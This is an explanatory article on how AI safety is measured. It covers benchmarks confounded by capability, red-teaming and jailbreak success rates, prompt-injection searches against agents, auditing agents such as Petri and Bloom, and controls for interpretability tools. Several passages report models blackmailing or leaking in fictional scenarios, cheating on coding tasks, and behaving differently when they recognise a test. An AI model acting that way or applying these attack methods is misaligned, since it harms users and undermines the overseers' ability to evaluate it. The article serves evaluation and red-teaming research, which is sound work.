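The team then compared the safety scores with three outcomes from outside the four benchmarks, controlling for general capability, which they measured with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. They ranked the models on capability, on a safety score and on an outcome, subtracted whatever capability predicted from the safety and outcome rankings, and correlated what was left.

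Capability had a correlation of +0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, and none of the safety scores correlated detectably with success after controlling for capability. With about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.62, so a moderate correlation between safety scores and success may still exist.

AgentHarm had an adjusted correlation of +0.72 with resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model break its rules. This is the study's best evidence that one of the scores measures something besides capability, though the interval is wide (+0.17 to +0.97). Because AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests, the result supports AgentHarm as a measure of that behaviour, not of safety in general. R-Judge specificity (−0.11) and InjecAgent (+0.21) had no clear correlation with jailbreak resistance.

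The third outcome was whether a model avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. More capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. When the team added newer models, for a total of 40, the correlation shrank to −0.16, though this change could be due to chance. Similarly capable models from different developers also differed a good deal in safety, which would be hard to explain if safety scores only measured capability.

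### Checking a score before using it

The easiest check is to score a policy that cannot have the ability in question. This requires only the scoring rule, not a model.

| Policy | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A judge that always answers "unsafe" | R-Judge F1 | 0.690 |
| The same judge | Balanced accuracy | 0.5 |
| A judge that always answers "safe" | Specificity | 1 |
| An agent that does nothing | AgentHarm safety | 1 |
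| A guesser that gives each digit a probability of 1/10 | Perplexity on a numerical answer | 10 |

A model's score means little without a relevant baseline, such as random guessing or an agent that does nothing. In an arithmetic test in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026), a technique for extending a model to longer texts reduced its perplexity at 16,384 tokens from over 100 to 15.38, but perplexity on the answer tokens alone was about 16, which is worse than random guessing. An agent that does nothing gets full marks on AgentHarm, so a benchmark like this also needs a score for useful work, which AgentDojo includes.

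The next step is to find out how much of the score general capability explains. The answer depends on the metric and the number of models. For the same verdicts by the same 20 models, R-Judge's balanced accuracy had a correlation of +0.71 with MMLU, while its specificity had a correlation of only +0.16. When Wang and colleagues had only nine models, the correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85.

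The researcher can then report the part of the score that is relevant to the question. For long documents, that is perplexity on key tokens or, better, accuracy on questions about distant passages. For a safety judge, it is recall and specificity, reported separately because missed dangers and false alarms have different consequences. For an agent given harmful instructions, it is refusals, counted separately from failed attempts.

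Whether to report the adjusted score or the original depends on what the user needs to know. Suppose that a safety score equals 0.8 × capability + 0.6 × caution, where capability and caution are independent and each has a variance of 1. Model X has a capability of 1 and a caution of 0, and model Y has −1 and 1. Their scores are 0.8 and −0.2, so X is ahead. Adjusting for capability removes the capability term, which leaves scores of 0 and 0.6 and puts Y ahead. A researcher who wants to know whether Y's safety training worked needs the adjusted score. But if the original score correctly predicts accidents, a hospital choosing between the two should buy X, because a model's caution doesn't help a patient whom its incompetence has harmed. The adjustment would remove 64% of the score's variance, all of which is relevant to the hospital.

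Adjusting for release date carries the same risk, because newer models may really be safer. Adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores can also remove too little, because these benchmarks test knowledge, not tool use or planning. An agent's "adjusted" safety score may still reflect a good deal of its skill with tools.

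## Searching for failures by red-teaming

A benchmark gives every model the same items, while *red-teaming* searches for new inputs that make a model fail, for example by giving out dangerous information. A second language model, the *attacker*, often writes the prompts, and a *judge*, which may be a simple rule or another model, decides which replies count as failures. The usual result is an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that the judge counts as making the model fail.

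"We red-teamed it" can answer any of four questions. In the table, q(x) is the chance that the model fails on prompt x, and p(x) is the share of prompts in real use that are x.

| Question | Quantity that answers it |
|---|---|
| Does a failure exist? | Whether q(x) is above some small threshold for at least one permitted prompt |
| How bad is the worst? | The largest q(x), or the greatest harm that any reply could do |
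| How many kinds are there? | The number of separate weaknesses behind the failures |
| How often will failures occur in use? | Σ p(x) q(x), the average of q over real prompts |

One verified example proves that a failure exists. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a critique of attack success rates, accepts this use of red-teaming as an "existence proof". A search may miss failures, so it gives only a minimum for how severe the worst failure is and how many kinds of failure exist. It doesn't show how often failures occur unless the researcher knows how the prompts tried in the search relate to the prompts people send.

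Suppose search A succeeds in 900 of 1,000 tries, always through the same weakness, and search B succeeds in 50 of 1,000 tries through ten other weaknesses. The attack success rates are 90% and 5%, but a developer who fixed everything search A found would fix one weakness and leave the ten that search B found. Suppose also that users write the kind of prompt A found once in 10 million conversations and each of the ten kinds B found once in 100,000, and that the model fails on every such prompt. In 10 million conversations, A's weakness causes one failure and B's weaknesses cause 1,000, a difference that can't be inferred from the success rates.

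### Why a success reward narrows the search

Many automated searches train the attacker by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. If the only reward is for success, the attacker maximises Σ wᵢsᵢ, where wᵢ is how often it uses attacks of kind i and sᵢ is how often that kind succeeds. This sum is highest when the attacker always uses the most successful kind. For example, if three kinds succeed 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, an equal mixture succeeds 77% of the time, compared with 90% for the first kind alone. If two kinds tie for the best success rate, every mixture of them earns the same reward, so the reward does not favour keeping both.

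Researchers can slow the narrowing by penalizing the attacker for moving away from the model it started as. The best mixture is then proportional to

(starting frequency) × exp(success rate / T),

a standard result that Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. T is the strength of the penalty. Take two kinds that start out equally common and succeed 90% and 60% of the time. With T = 0.3, the better one makes up 73% of the attacks, and with T = 0.05 it makes up 99.8%.

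An early experiment showed the same pattern. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier to detect offensive replies. Before reinforcement learning, the question-writing model produced half a million questions, and 3.7% drew offensive replies. After reinforcement learning with a weak penalty for departing from the original model, the rate was over 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human testers.

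*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) shows that the problem persists. Tava trained an attacker and its target in alternation, rewarding the attacker only for success, and measured variety by turning each attack into a list of numbers and averaging the distance between attacks written for the same harmful request. By the end of three runs, this distance had fallen by 37–39%, while success at the first attempt had risen from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. The attacks had also become longer, which by itself tends to reduce the distance, but a comparison of texts of similar length still showed a fall of 28–32%. In two of the runs, variety first rose by 41% and 66%, so a check after one or two rounds of training would have missed the later decline.

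*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), a follow-up, found that attacks also became less varied when the target never changed. After 12 updates, the attacker kept 50% of its original variety against a fixed target and 89% against one that was learning to resist. From the start, successful attacks were less varied than attacks overall, and new attacks that resembled earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures. This is consistent with the explanation that rewarding success reduces variety, but Tava ran each condition only once and did not try a different reward.

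### Rewarding variety

The obvious fix is to reward variety. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) included a term in the attacker's reward for variety within each batch of prompts, and without that term the search collapsed onto a very narrow set. Later methods reward novelty, keep the best attack of each type, or set the attacker many different goals. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives each goal its own success criterion, so an attacker that can achieve only one goal gets little reward.

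When *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) added a term for variety, success fell slightly on the kinds of goal used in training and rose on new kinds. Adding the term under some other settings, including the best ones found without it, made training collapse for reasons the study could not explain.

A more basic difficulty is that these rewards need a measure of variety, which may not capture whether attacks exploit different weaknesses. Suppose the reward is the chance of success plus half the distance from earlier attacks. Rewording a known attack might give a 90% chance of success and a distance of 0.4, for a total of 1.1. An attack on a new weakness might give a 30% chance of success and a distance of 0.5, for a total of 0.55, so the search will keep rewording known attacks.

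*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in searches for hidden instructions that mislead AI agents. Two leading methods encouraged varied text, which their attackers could produce by rephrasing a few strategies. The team then trained agents to resist the attacks each method had found. One method had succeeded in 69% of its attempts and the other in 33%, but the first method's attacks were less useful for training. The agent trained on them still failed 47.5% of the time under the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks, compared with 27.5% after training on the second method's attacks. The two methods differ in other ways, so variety may explain only part of the gap.

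He and colleagues propose describing attacks with a sparse dictionary and rewarding successful attacks that the existing entries cannot explain. The resulting agents were much more robust, though the team also changed how it trained them. The number of entries is a good count of weaknesses only if each entry matches one weakness, and sparse autoencoder entries often don't match single concepts.

Tava's runs show that the distance between attacks can be a poor guide to how many kinds there are. At the end of one run, 79% of the successful attacks belonged to a single broad family, according to automatic labels. In another, four families each had between 17% and 32%. Yet the two attackers had kept almost the same share of their original variety, measured by distance: 64% and 62%. To count a model's weaknesses, someone should therefore group the successes by cause and have people check the groups,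 which Tava did not do.

### When success rates can be compared

An attack success rate depends heavily on the number of tries. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 tries and 98% in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attack methods on a Llama 2 model. The first method took the best of 392 replies to each request, and the second took a single reply. The two rates estimate different quantities, so they do not show that the first method is better.

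Repeating the same request is also a strong baseline. A large study of 17 attack methods allowed about 50 tries per request, and its best method reached an 88% success rate on one Llama 2 model. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model the same requests unaltered, 50 times each, and got at least one success on 83% of them. They used a different judge, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the 17 methods scored below 60% on Llama 2. A new attack method should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of tries.

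A researcher also cannot convert a rate for one try into a rate for many by putting the average into the formula. Suppose two models each fail on 20% of single tries. Model X always fails on one request in five and never on the others, so its rate after 100 tries is still 20%. Model Y has a 20% chance of failing on every request, so its rate after 100 tries is almost 100%. Model X is therefore safer if an attacker can try again. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they changed the settings that control randomness in a model's replies. The average for single tries stayed at about 20% over most of the range, but the rate for 49 tries rose because more requests had a small chance of causing a failure.

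Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing, which rules out comparing success in one try with success in 392, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. The choice of requests can break the second condition. In the study of 17 methods, the success rate for forbidden political requests was above 80% on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in that category, and that two were clearly harmless. A model that answered those two was behaving correctly, but the study would have counted both answers as failures.

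The judge's errors can make equally safe models look different. If a is the true failure rate, the expected measured rate for single tries is

(share of real failures caught) × a + (share of acceptable replies wrongly flagged) × (1 − a).

Suppose two models each have a true failure rate of 50%. On the first model, the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable replies. On the second, it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of acceptable replies. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack method.

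False alarms do far more damage when there are many tries. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies, independently, will find at least one "success" in 392 replies 98% of the time, even if the model never fails. Before trusting a best-of-many rate, a researcher can run the whole procedure on harmless replies and check the rate it produces.

### Scorers that count empty answers

Even a consistent judge may apply the wrong rule. Many studies counted an attack as successful if the model did not refuse, even if its reply was nonsense. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce one method's claimed success rate of 43% and got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies.

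They then compared nine automatic scorers with human ratings of 1,361 replies from four models under 17 attack methods. People rated each reply from 0 to 1 for how fully the attack had succeeded. The table shows five of the scorers, and its last column compares each scorer's ranking of the attack methods with the human ranking.

| Scorer | Average error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
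| Looks for standard words of refusal | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Asks a model whether the reply was a refusal | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| Uses a filter for harmful content | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench, a trained classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, using written criteria | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The two scorers based on refusal exaggerated success and tended to rank the methods in the wrong order. In further experiments, Souly and colleagues found that this was because the methods that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable. So an attack could produce many non-refusals because it had left the model unable to give a useful answer.

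The StrongREJECT score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A vague, unconvincing reply scores 0, the same as a refusal. The small average error partly reflects errors that cancel out. On replies that people rated above 0, the score was off by 0.20 on average. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) ran six scorers on the same underlying model and still found substantial differences in how well they agreed with people. The two best, one of them StrongREJECT, both split the judgement into smaller parts.

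Counting non-refusals is a reasonable way to test whether refusal training holds, but it is a mistake to report the count as the amount of harmful help an attacker could obtain.

### How often a failure will occur

A failure matters more if ordinary users are likely to trigger it, so some searches require prompts that a person might write. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* goes further and trains the attacker to approximate the distribution of prompts given that the behaviour occurred. This is proportional to p(x)q(x), the probability of a prompt times the chance that it causes the behaviour. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up 1 in 1,000 prompts and causes the behaviour 1% of the time, and another makes up 1 in a million and causes it 90% of the time. The first accounts for 92% of the cases caused by the two kinds, so it should make up most of the search's output.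 A search rewarded only for success would choose the second. The approach still depends on a language model's estimate of how likely each prompt is, which may not match what users send.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, also trains attackers to write realistic prompts. Rare behaviours are hard to search for because almost every attempt receives no reward. According to *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk from the lab, drawing samples from a separate model gives a smoother reward. The result is the *propensity bound*, which the lab describes on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page as a lower limit on how often and how much a model's responses meet a stated criterion. A high bound is informative, but the true value may be much higher than the bound, so a low bound is not evidence of safety. Finding a realistic prompt also does not show how many users will write it.

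Wu and Hilton show how a search could produce a frequency. Their target quantity is the probability that an input drawn from a known distribution causes a certain output. In *importance sampling*, the search draws inputs from a different distribution that favours the output, and the researcher weights each success by

(probability under the original distribution) / (probability under the search).

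Suppose a trigger appears in one input in a million and always causes a failure. A search that produces the trigger half the time has a success rate of 50%. Each success has a weight of 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002, so 500 successes in 1,000 tries give an estimate of 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in a million, which is correct. But if there is a second, equally common trigger that the search never produces, the true frequency is two in a million while the estimate stays at one in a million, so narrowing leads to underestimates here too.

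Wu and Hilton tested the idea on very small language models, with outputs whose true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured those probabilities by running about 4 billion random inputs, then gave each method about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling generally did better than extrapolating from the model's activations, and both beat ordinary random sampling. The inputs came from artificial distributions with known probabilities, which nobody can write down for real users' prompts.

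The ranking of these methods depends on how their errors are scored. Wu and Hilton's loss for a true probability p and an estimate e is p/e − ln(p/e) − 1, so an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7 and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduced a new estimator and compared it with the strongest existing one on three small models. When the loss treated both errors about equally, the new estimator did better in two models and nearly tied in the third. When the loss heavily penalized underestimates, the older method could win because its estimates tended to be too high. That bias may suit someone looking for catastrophic risks but may not suit someone with few staff to investigate false alarms.

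*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) works with larger models and estimates the probability that each query produces the behaviour. The paper distinguishes three measures: the largest of these probabilities, the share of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one reply. These can differ widely. If 1,000 queries each have a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, the largest probability is only 0.1%, but the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

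One way to forecast the worst query in a large deployment is to fit a line to the ten riskiest queries in a small test. The method assumes that −ln(probability of failure) shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In a made-up case, the riskiest of 100 queries has a 0.03% chance of producing a failure (−ln = 8), and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1.8% chance (−ln = 4). The forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 queries is then 14% (−ln = 2), and for the riskiest of 100,000 it is 37% (−ln = 1).

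On requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The forecasts are accurate enough to be useful as an early warning, but they assume that later queries resemble the test queries. In these experiments a language model wrote both, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails. Jones and colleagues also point out that an optimised search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss common ones by searching in the wrong place.

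### Auditing agents

Automated auditing agents combine searching and scoring in longer conversations. Anthropic released one such agent, Petri, in 2025. An auditor model receives a short description of a scenario, plays the user and simulates any tools, and a judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, is a collaboration with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute and includes over 170 scenarios.

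Petri is designed to explore, so its auditor can go back and try a different approach. This helps it find failures but makes the results a poor estimate of how often they occur. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could bring out a behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". If a model misbehaves in 10 of 181 scenarios, its rate is 5.5%, and adding ten more scenarios that bring out the same misbehaviour would raise it to 10.5%. Anthropic therefore recommends relative scores, but those can also depend on the mix of scenarios. If one model misbehaves only in scenarios about money and another only in scenarios about being shut down, which model looks worse depends on which type of scenario is more common.

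Bloom, by contrast, is designed for measurement. The researcher describes a behaviour, and the tool invents many scenarios, runs them and scores each transcript from 1 to 10 (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). The *elicitation rate* is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Each conversation continues until Bloom's agent brings out the behaviour or reaches the maximum number of turns, so the tool mainly measures whether the agent can succeed within that limit. If each turn had a 10% chance of success, a limit of five turns would give a rate of 41%, and a limit of 20 would give 88%. Gupta and colleagues advise reporting the full configuration with every result.

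Nobody knows the true prevalence of these behaviours, so the team checked Bloom indirectly. For nine of ten quirks, Bloom distinguished ordinary models from versions instructed to have the quirk. For the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. The best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts, although the team had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes. These checks support using Bloom to compare models under one configuration, but they do not show that its rates match real use. Changing the model that plays the user can also alter the results greatly. For one quirk, most such models produced a gap of about six points between the instructed and ordinary versions, but GPT-5 produced a gap of one.

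Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Anthropic rewrote Petri's scenarios and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise unrealistic messages. Together, the changes reduced Claude models' stated suspicions of a test by a median of 47%. However, several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Judging from the transcripts, the more realistic scenarios seemed to have made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, so some models missed them. A lower score after such a change doesn't necessarily mean the earlier score was too high.

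In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on coding tasks did not change significantly. The lack of realism had therefore not visibly distorted the cheating rate, though most audits could still be distinguished from real use.

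## Testing the tool where the answer is known

A researcher can check a prediction about a tool's implicit target by running the tool on a case where the answer is known. In a *null control* there is nothing to find, and in a *planted-signal control* the tool should find something the researcher put there. The judge that always outputs "unsafe" was a null control, while the words "Banana" and "Shed" and the 2,048 concepts in the crosscoder test were planted signals.

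A researcher needs both null controls and planted signals, because a tool that never reports anything passes every null control, and a tool that reports everything finds every planted signal.

### Null controls and saliency maps

A null control involves four choices:

1. What to destroy. This should be whatever the finding is about. If the finding concerns what a network has learned, the researcher replaces the learned weights with random ones. If it concerns the link between images and their labels, the researcher shuffles the labels and retrains.
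2. What to keep. Ideally this is everything else, including the architecture, the inputs and the overall size of the weights, so that a change in the result has only one explanation.
3. How much of the analysis to repeat. It is safest to repeat all of it, including the steps where people or language models select and label results, because false findings can arise there too.
4. How to compare the two results, and how large a difference will count. The researcher should settle this before looking.

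The best-known early test of this kind on neural networks was of *saliency maps*, pictures that highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, or how much the classifier's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Guided backpropagation* sets negative values to zero while calculating the gradient, which gives cleaner pictures.

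Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several such methods in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new images. Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. The maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same when the weights became random, so someone using them to debug a classifier would have seen nearly the same picture if the classifier had learned nothing. These maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

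Whether two maps look similar can depend on whether the comparison includes signs. Some methods make a map by multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 5 and 5. With gradients of 1, −2, 3 and −1, the map is 0, 0, 15, −5. With random gradients of 2, 1, −1 and 2, it is 0, 0, −5, 10. Both maps highlight the last two pixels because the first two are black, but the signs are reversed. Adebayo and colleagues saw this on real images. After they randomised many layers, a bird was still visible in such maps, and the maps stayed similar to the originals when the researchers ignored the signs. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost at once.

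Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that an unchanged map is a fault only if the correct map should have changed. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, the trained network's map should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may well do the same. They therefore built tasks where the correct maps would differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed the test.

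This weakens the case for rejecting guided backpropagation altogether. But the maps of ordinary single-object photographs still cannot show whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also point out that plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass the revised test, so the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Autoencoders on random language models

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by whether people or language models can explain its entries. In the automated version, one language model reads passages that activate an entry and writes an explanation. A model then uses the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activate the entry. The entry's *interpretability score* is higher when these judgements are more accurate.

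In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions and a noise control. An *embedding* is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights | Interpretability score | Tokens that activate an entry |
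|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | High | More varied in later layers |
| Randomised except for embeddings | Learned | Random, with the learned mean and variance | Often similar to trained | Few |
| Fully randomised | Random, with the learned mean and variance | Random, with the learned mean and variance | Often similar to trained | Few |
| Before training | Initial random values | Initial random values | Often similar to trained | Few |
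| Noise control | New random numbers at each occurrence | Learned | Near chance | Many |

Trained and random models scored furthest apart at the smallest size and similarly at the largest. Scores fell to near chance only in the noise control, where a word had a different embedding each time it appeared. This suggests that the score depends mainly on regularities in the text that reach the activations, whether or not the model has learned to use them. For example, an entry that activates on the word "bank" is easy to explain in any of the first four versions.

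The last column of the table summarises a different measure, which did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each entry, the team calculated the entropy,

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the entry's activation that falls on token t. An entry that activates only on "bank" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it stayed low. But high entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction, because the noise control had consistently high entropy. Its entries activated on many tokens with nothing in common. Entropy is informative only for entries that also have a good explanation.

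Heap and colleagues add an important caution, which is that a random network still preserves structure in its input. Suppose that the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of features, most of them zero, and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

Only the directions of the features have changed, so an autoencoder could correctly recover features of the text from an untrained network. In simple simulations, random two-layer networks even seemed to make unstructured input sparser. The similar scores therefore show that a high score is not evidence of learned computation. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders produce spurious entries or miss what trained models have learned, and the scores do not show either.

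### Planting 3,200 features

A planted-signal control needs signals like the one in question, in a setting like the real one. The researcher knows every feature in artificial activations exactly, but these activations may lack the correlations that make real data difficult. A behaviour trained into a real model is more realistic, though the training may leave other traces. In either case, the researcher decides in advance what will count as finding the signal. They then make the signal weaker or rarer until the tool fails, because success on strong signals alone shows only that the tool is not broken.

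Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features of similar size in artificial activations of 100 numbers. Each feature had a random direction, and about 20 were active at a time. They configured four types of autoencoder to match the data, with 3,200 dictionary entries and a target of 20 active ones. To measure recovery, they found the dictionary direction closest to each planted direction.

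In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The rule of frequency times squared size predicts this preference for common features. Frequencies ranged from about 0.0003% to 6.3% of inputs, so an entry for the most common feature was worth roughly 20,000 times as much as one for the rarest.

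How bad these figures are depends on the question. Given that range of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. TopK could therefore have missed more than half of the features while still capturing almost all occurrences. That might be good enough for summarising typical inputs, but not for an audit that depends on a rare feature.

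In the other version, every feature was equally common, so frequency cannot explain the results. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible. The other three explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 planted directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any dictionary direction. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because it fixes the number of active entries for every input, which leaves less room for other solutions that reconstruct the activations equally well.

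TopK's success is not a good reason to choose it for real models. When the team applied it to Gemma 2 2B, it had no clear advantage over partly random versions of itself.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues used partly random autoencoders as a null control. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three restricted kinds. The first froze the dictionary directions at random values. The second let the directions move but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The third froze the encoder weights, which largely determine which inputs activate each dictionary entry.

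The restricted versions scored close to the ordinary ones on all four standard measures: variance explained (0.79 against 0.85), interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), classifying text with a single entry (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same.

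These figures come from whichever restricted version did best on each measure. On Gemma, no single restricted version of BatchTopK matched the trained one on every measure.

| Version | Variance explained | Classification with one entry | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
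| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The second row is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can still turn an entry a long way towards a real feature. With a stricter limit of 0.95, variance explained fell to 0.69, classification to 0.64 and editing to 0.68.

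Freezing the encoder is the harshest test of interpretability, because the score depends on which inputs activate an entry. About 30% of the entries in the frozen-encoder version scored above 0.7, which is more than one might expect from random weights. The trained version did much better, with an average score of 0.90.

Across three model layers, two autoencoder types and five ways of setting up the restrictions, the fully trained version did significantly better than the restricted one in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on classification and 20 of 30 on editing. Training clearly helps, but it adds so little to some of the scores that a good score does not show that a dictionary has found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. They recommend training the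 restricted versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure.

### Replies and better measures

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, later tested the measures themselves by evaluating the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. For classification with one entry, two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap of 0.03 between trained and frozen dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which lowers the threshold, but a measure this noisy could still miss a real difference. A version of the measure that uses 113 datasets instead of five had a threshold of 0.004.

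Chanin also tested measures on artificial data, using both damaged autoencoders and a perfect one built from the planted features. Including the perfect one is useful because a measure that scores the right answer poorly is no better than one that scores a random answer well. Two measures from the SAEBench collection did badly in the audit. At some settings, their scores fell as training progressed, as if training made the autoencoder worse.

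*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders for an image model with two null controls, an untrained autoencoder and random activations. Scores on measures that match entries to labelled concepts were clearly lower for both controls. Scores on two other measures hardly changed, and one of these measures gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones. Null controls can therefore help researchers choose a measure as well as reject one.

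Results on planted features conflict. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, created a more realistic test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, some of which tend to occur together or appear only when a more general feature does. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered features best, despite poor reconstruction. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four types of autoencoder on the same benchmark, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, so the two papers disagree only about Matryoshka. Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso paired each dictionary entry with a different planted feature and averaged over the pairs, while Korznikov and colleagues averaged over all the planted features, including any the dictionary had no room for.

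According to both studies, good reconstruction does not guarantee recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound because they designed its data to satisfy the assumption behind autoencoders, that activations are sums of a few feature directions. An autoencoder that fails on these data is unlikely to succeed on a real model, whose activations may not satisfy the assumption.

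### Stating the sensitivity

"The tool found all the planted signals" is not a complete result, because it leaves out how many there were and how strong they were. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of finding all of n independent signals is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 planted signals, m is 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14, so a tool that finds all 20 could still have a miss rate of about 14%. Lowering the limit to 5% requires 59 signals without a miss, and lowering it to 1% requires 299. The same formula applies to null controls, so a tool that raises no false alarms in 20 null runs could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 14%.

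Suppose a researcher plants 20 different features at each of three frequencies, with the following invented results.

| Share of tokens with the feature | Found, out of 20 | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 22% |
| 0.01% | 4 | 93% |

If the tool then finds no sign of deception in a real model, the researcher can say that it would probably have detected a deception feature active on at least 0.1% of tokens. The result is almost no evidence about whether the model has a deception feature active on only 0.01% of tokens.

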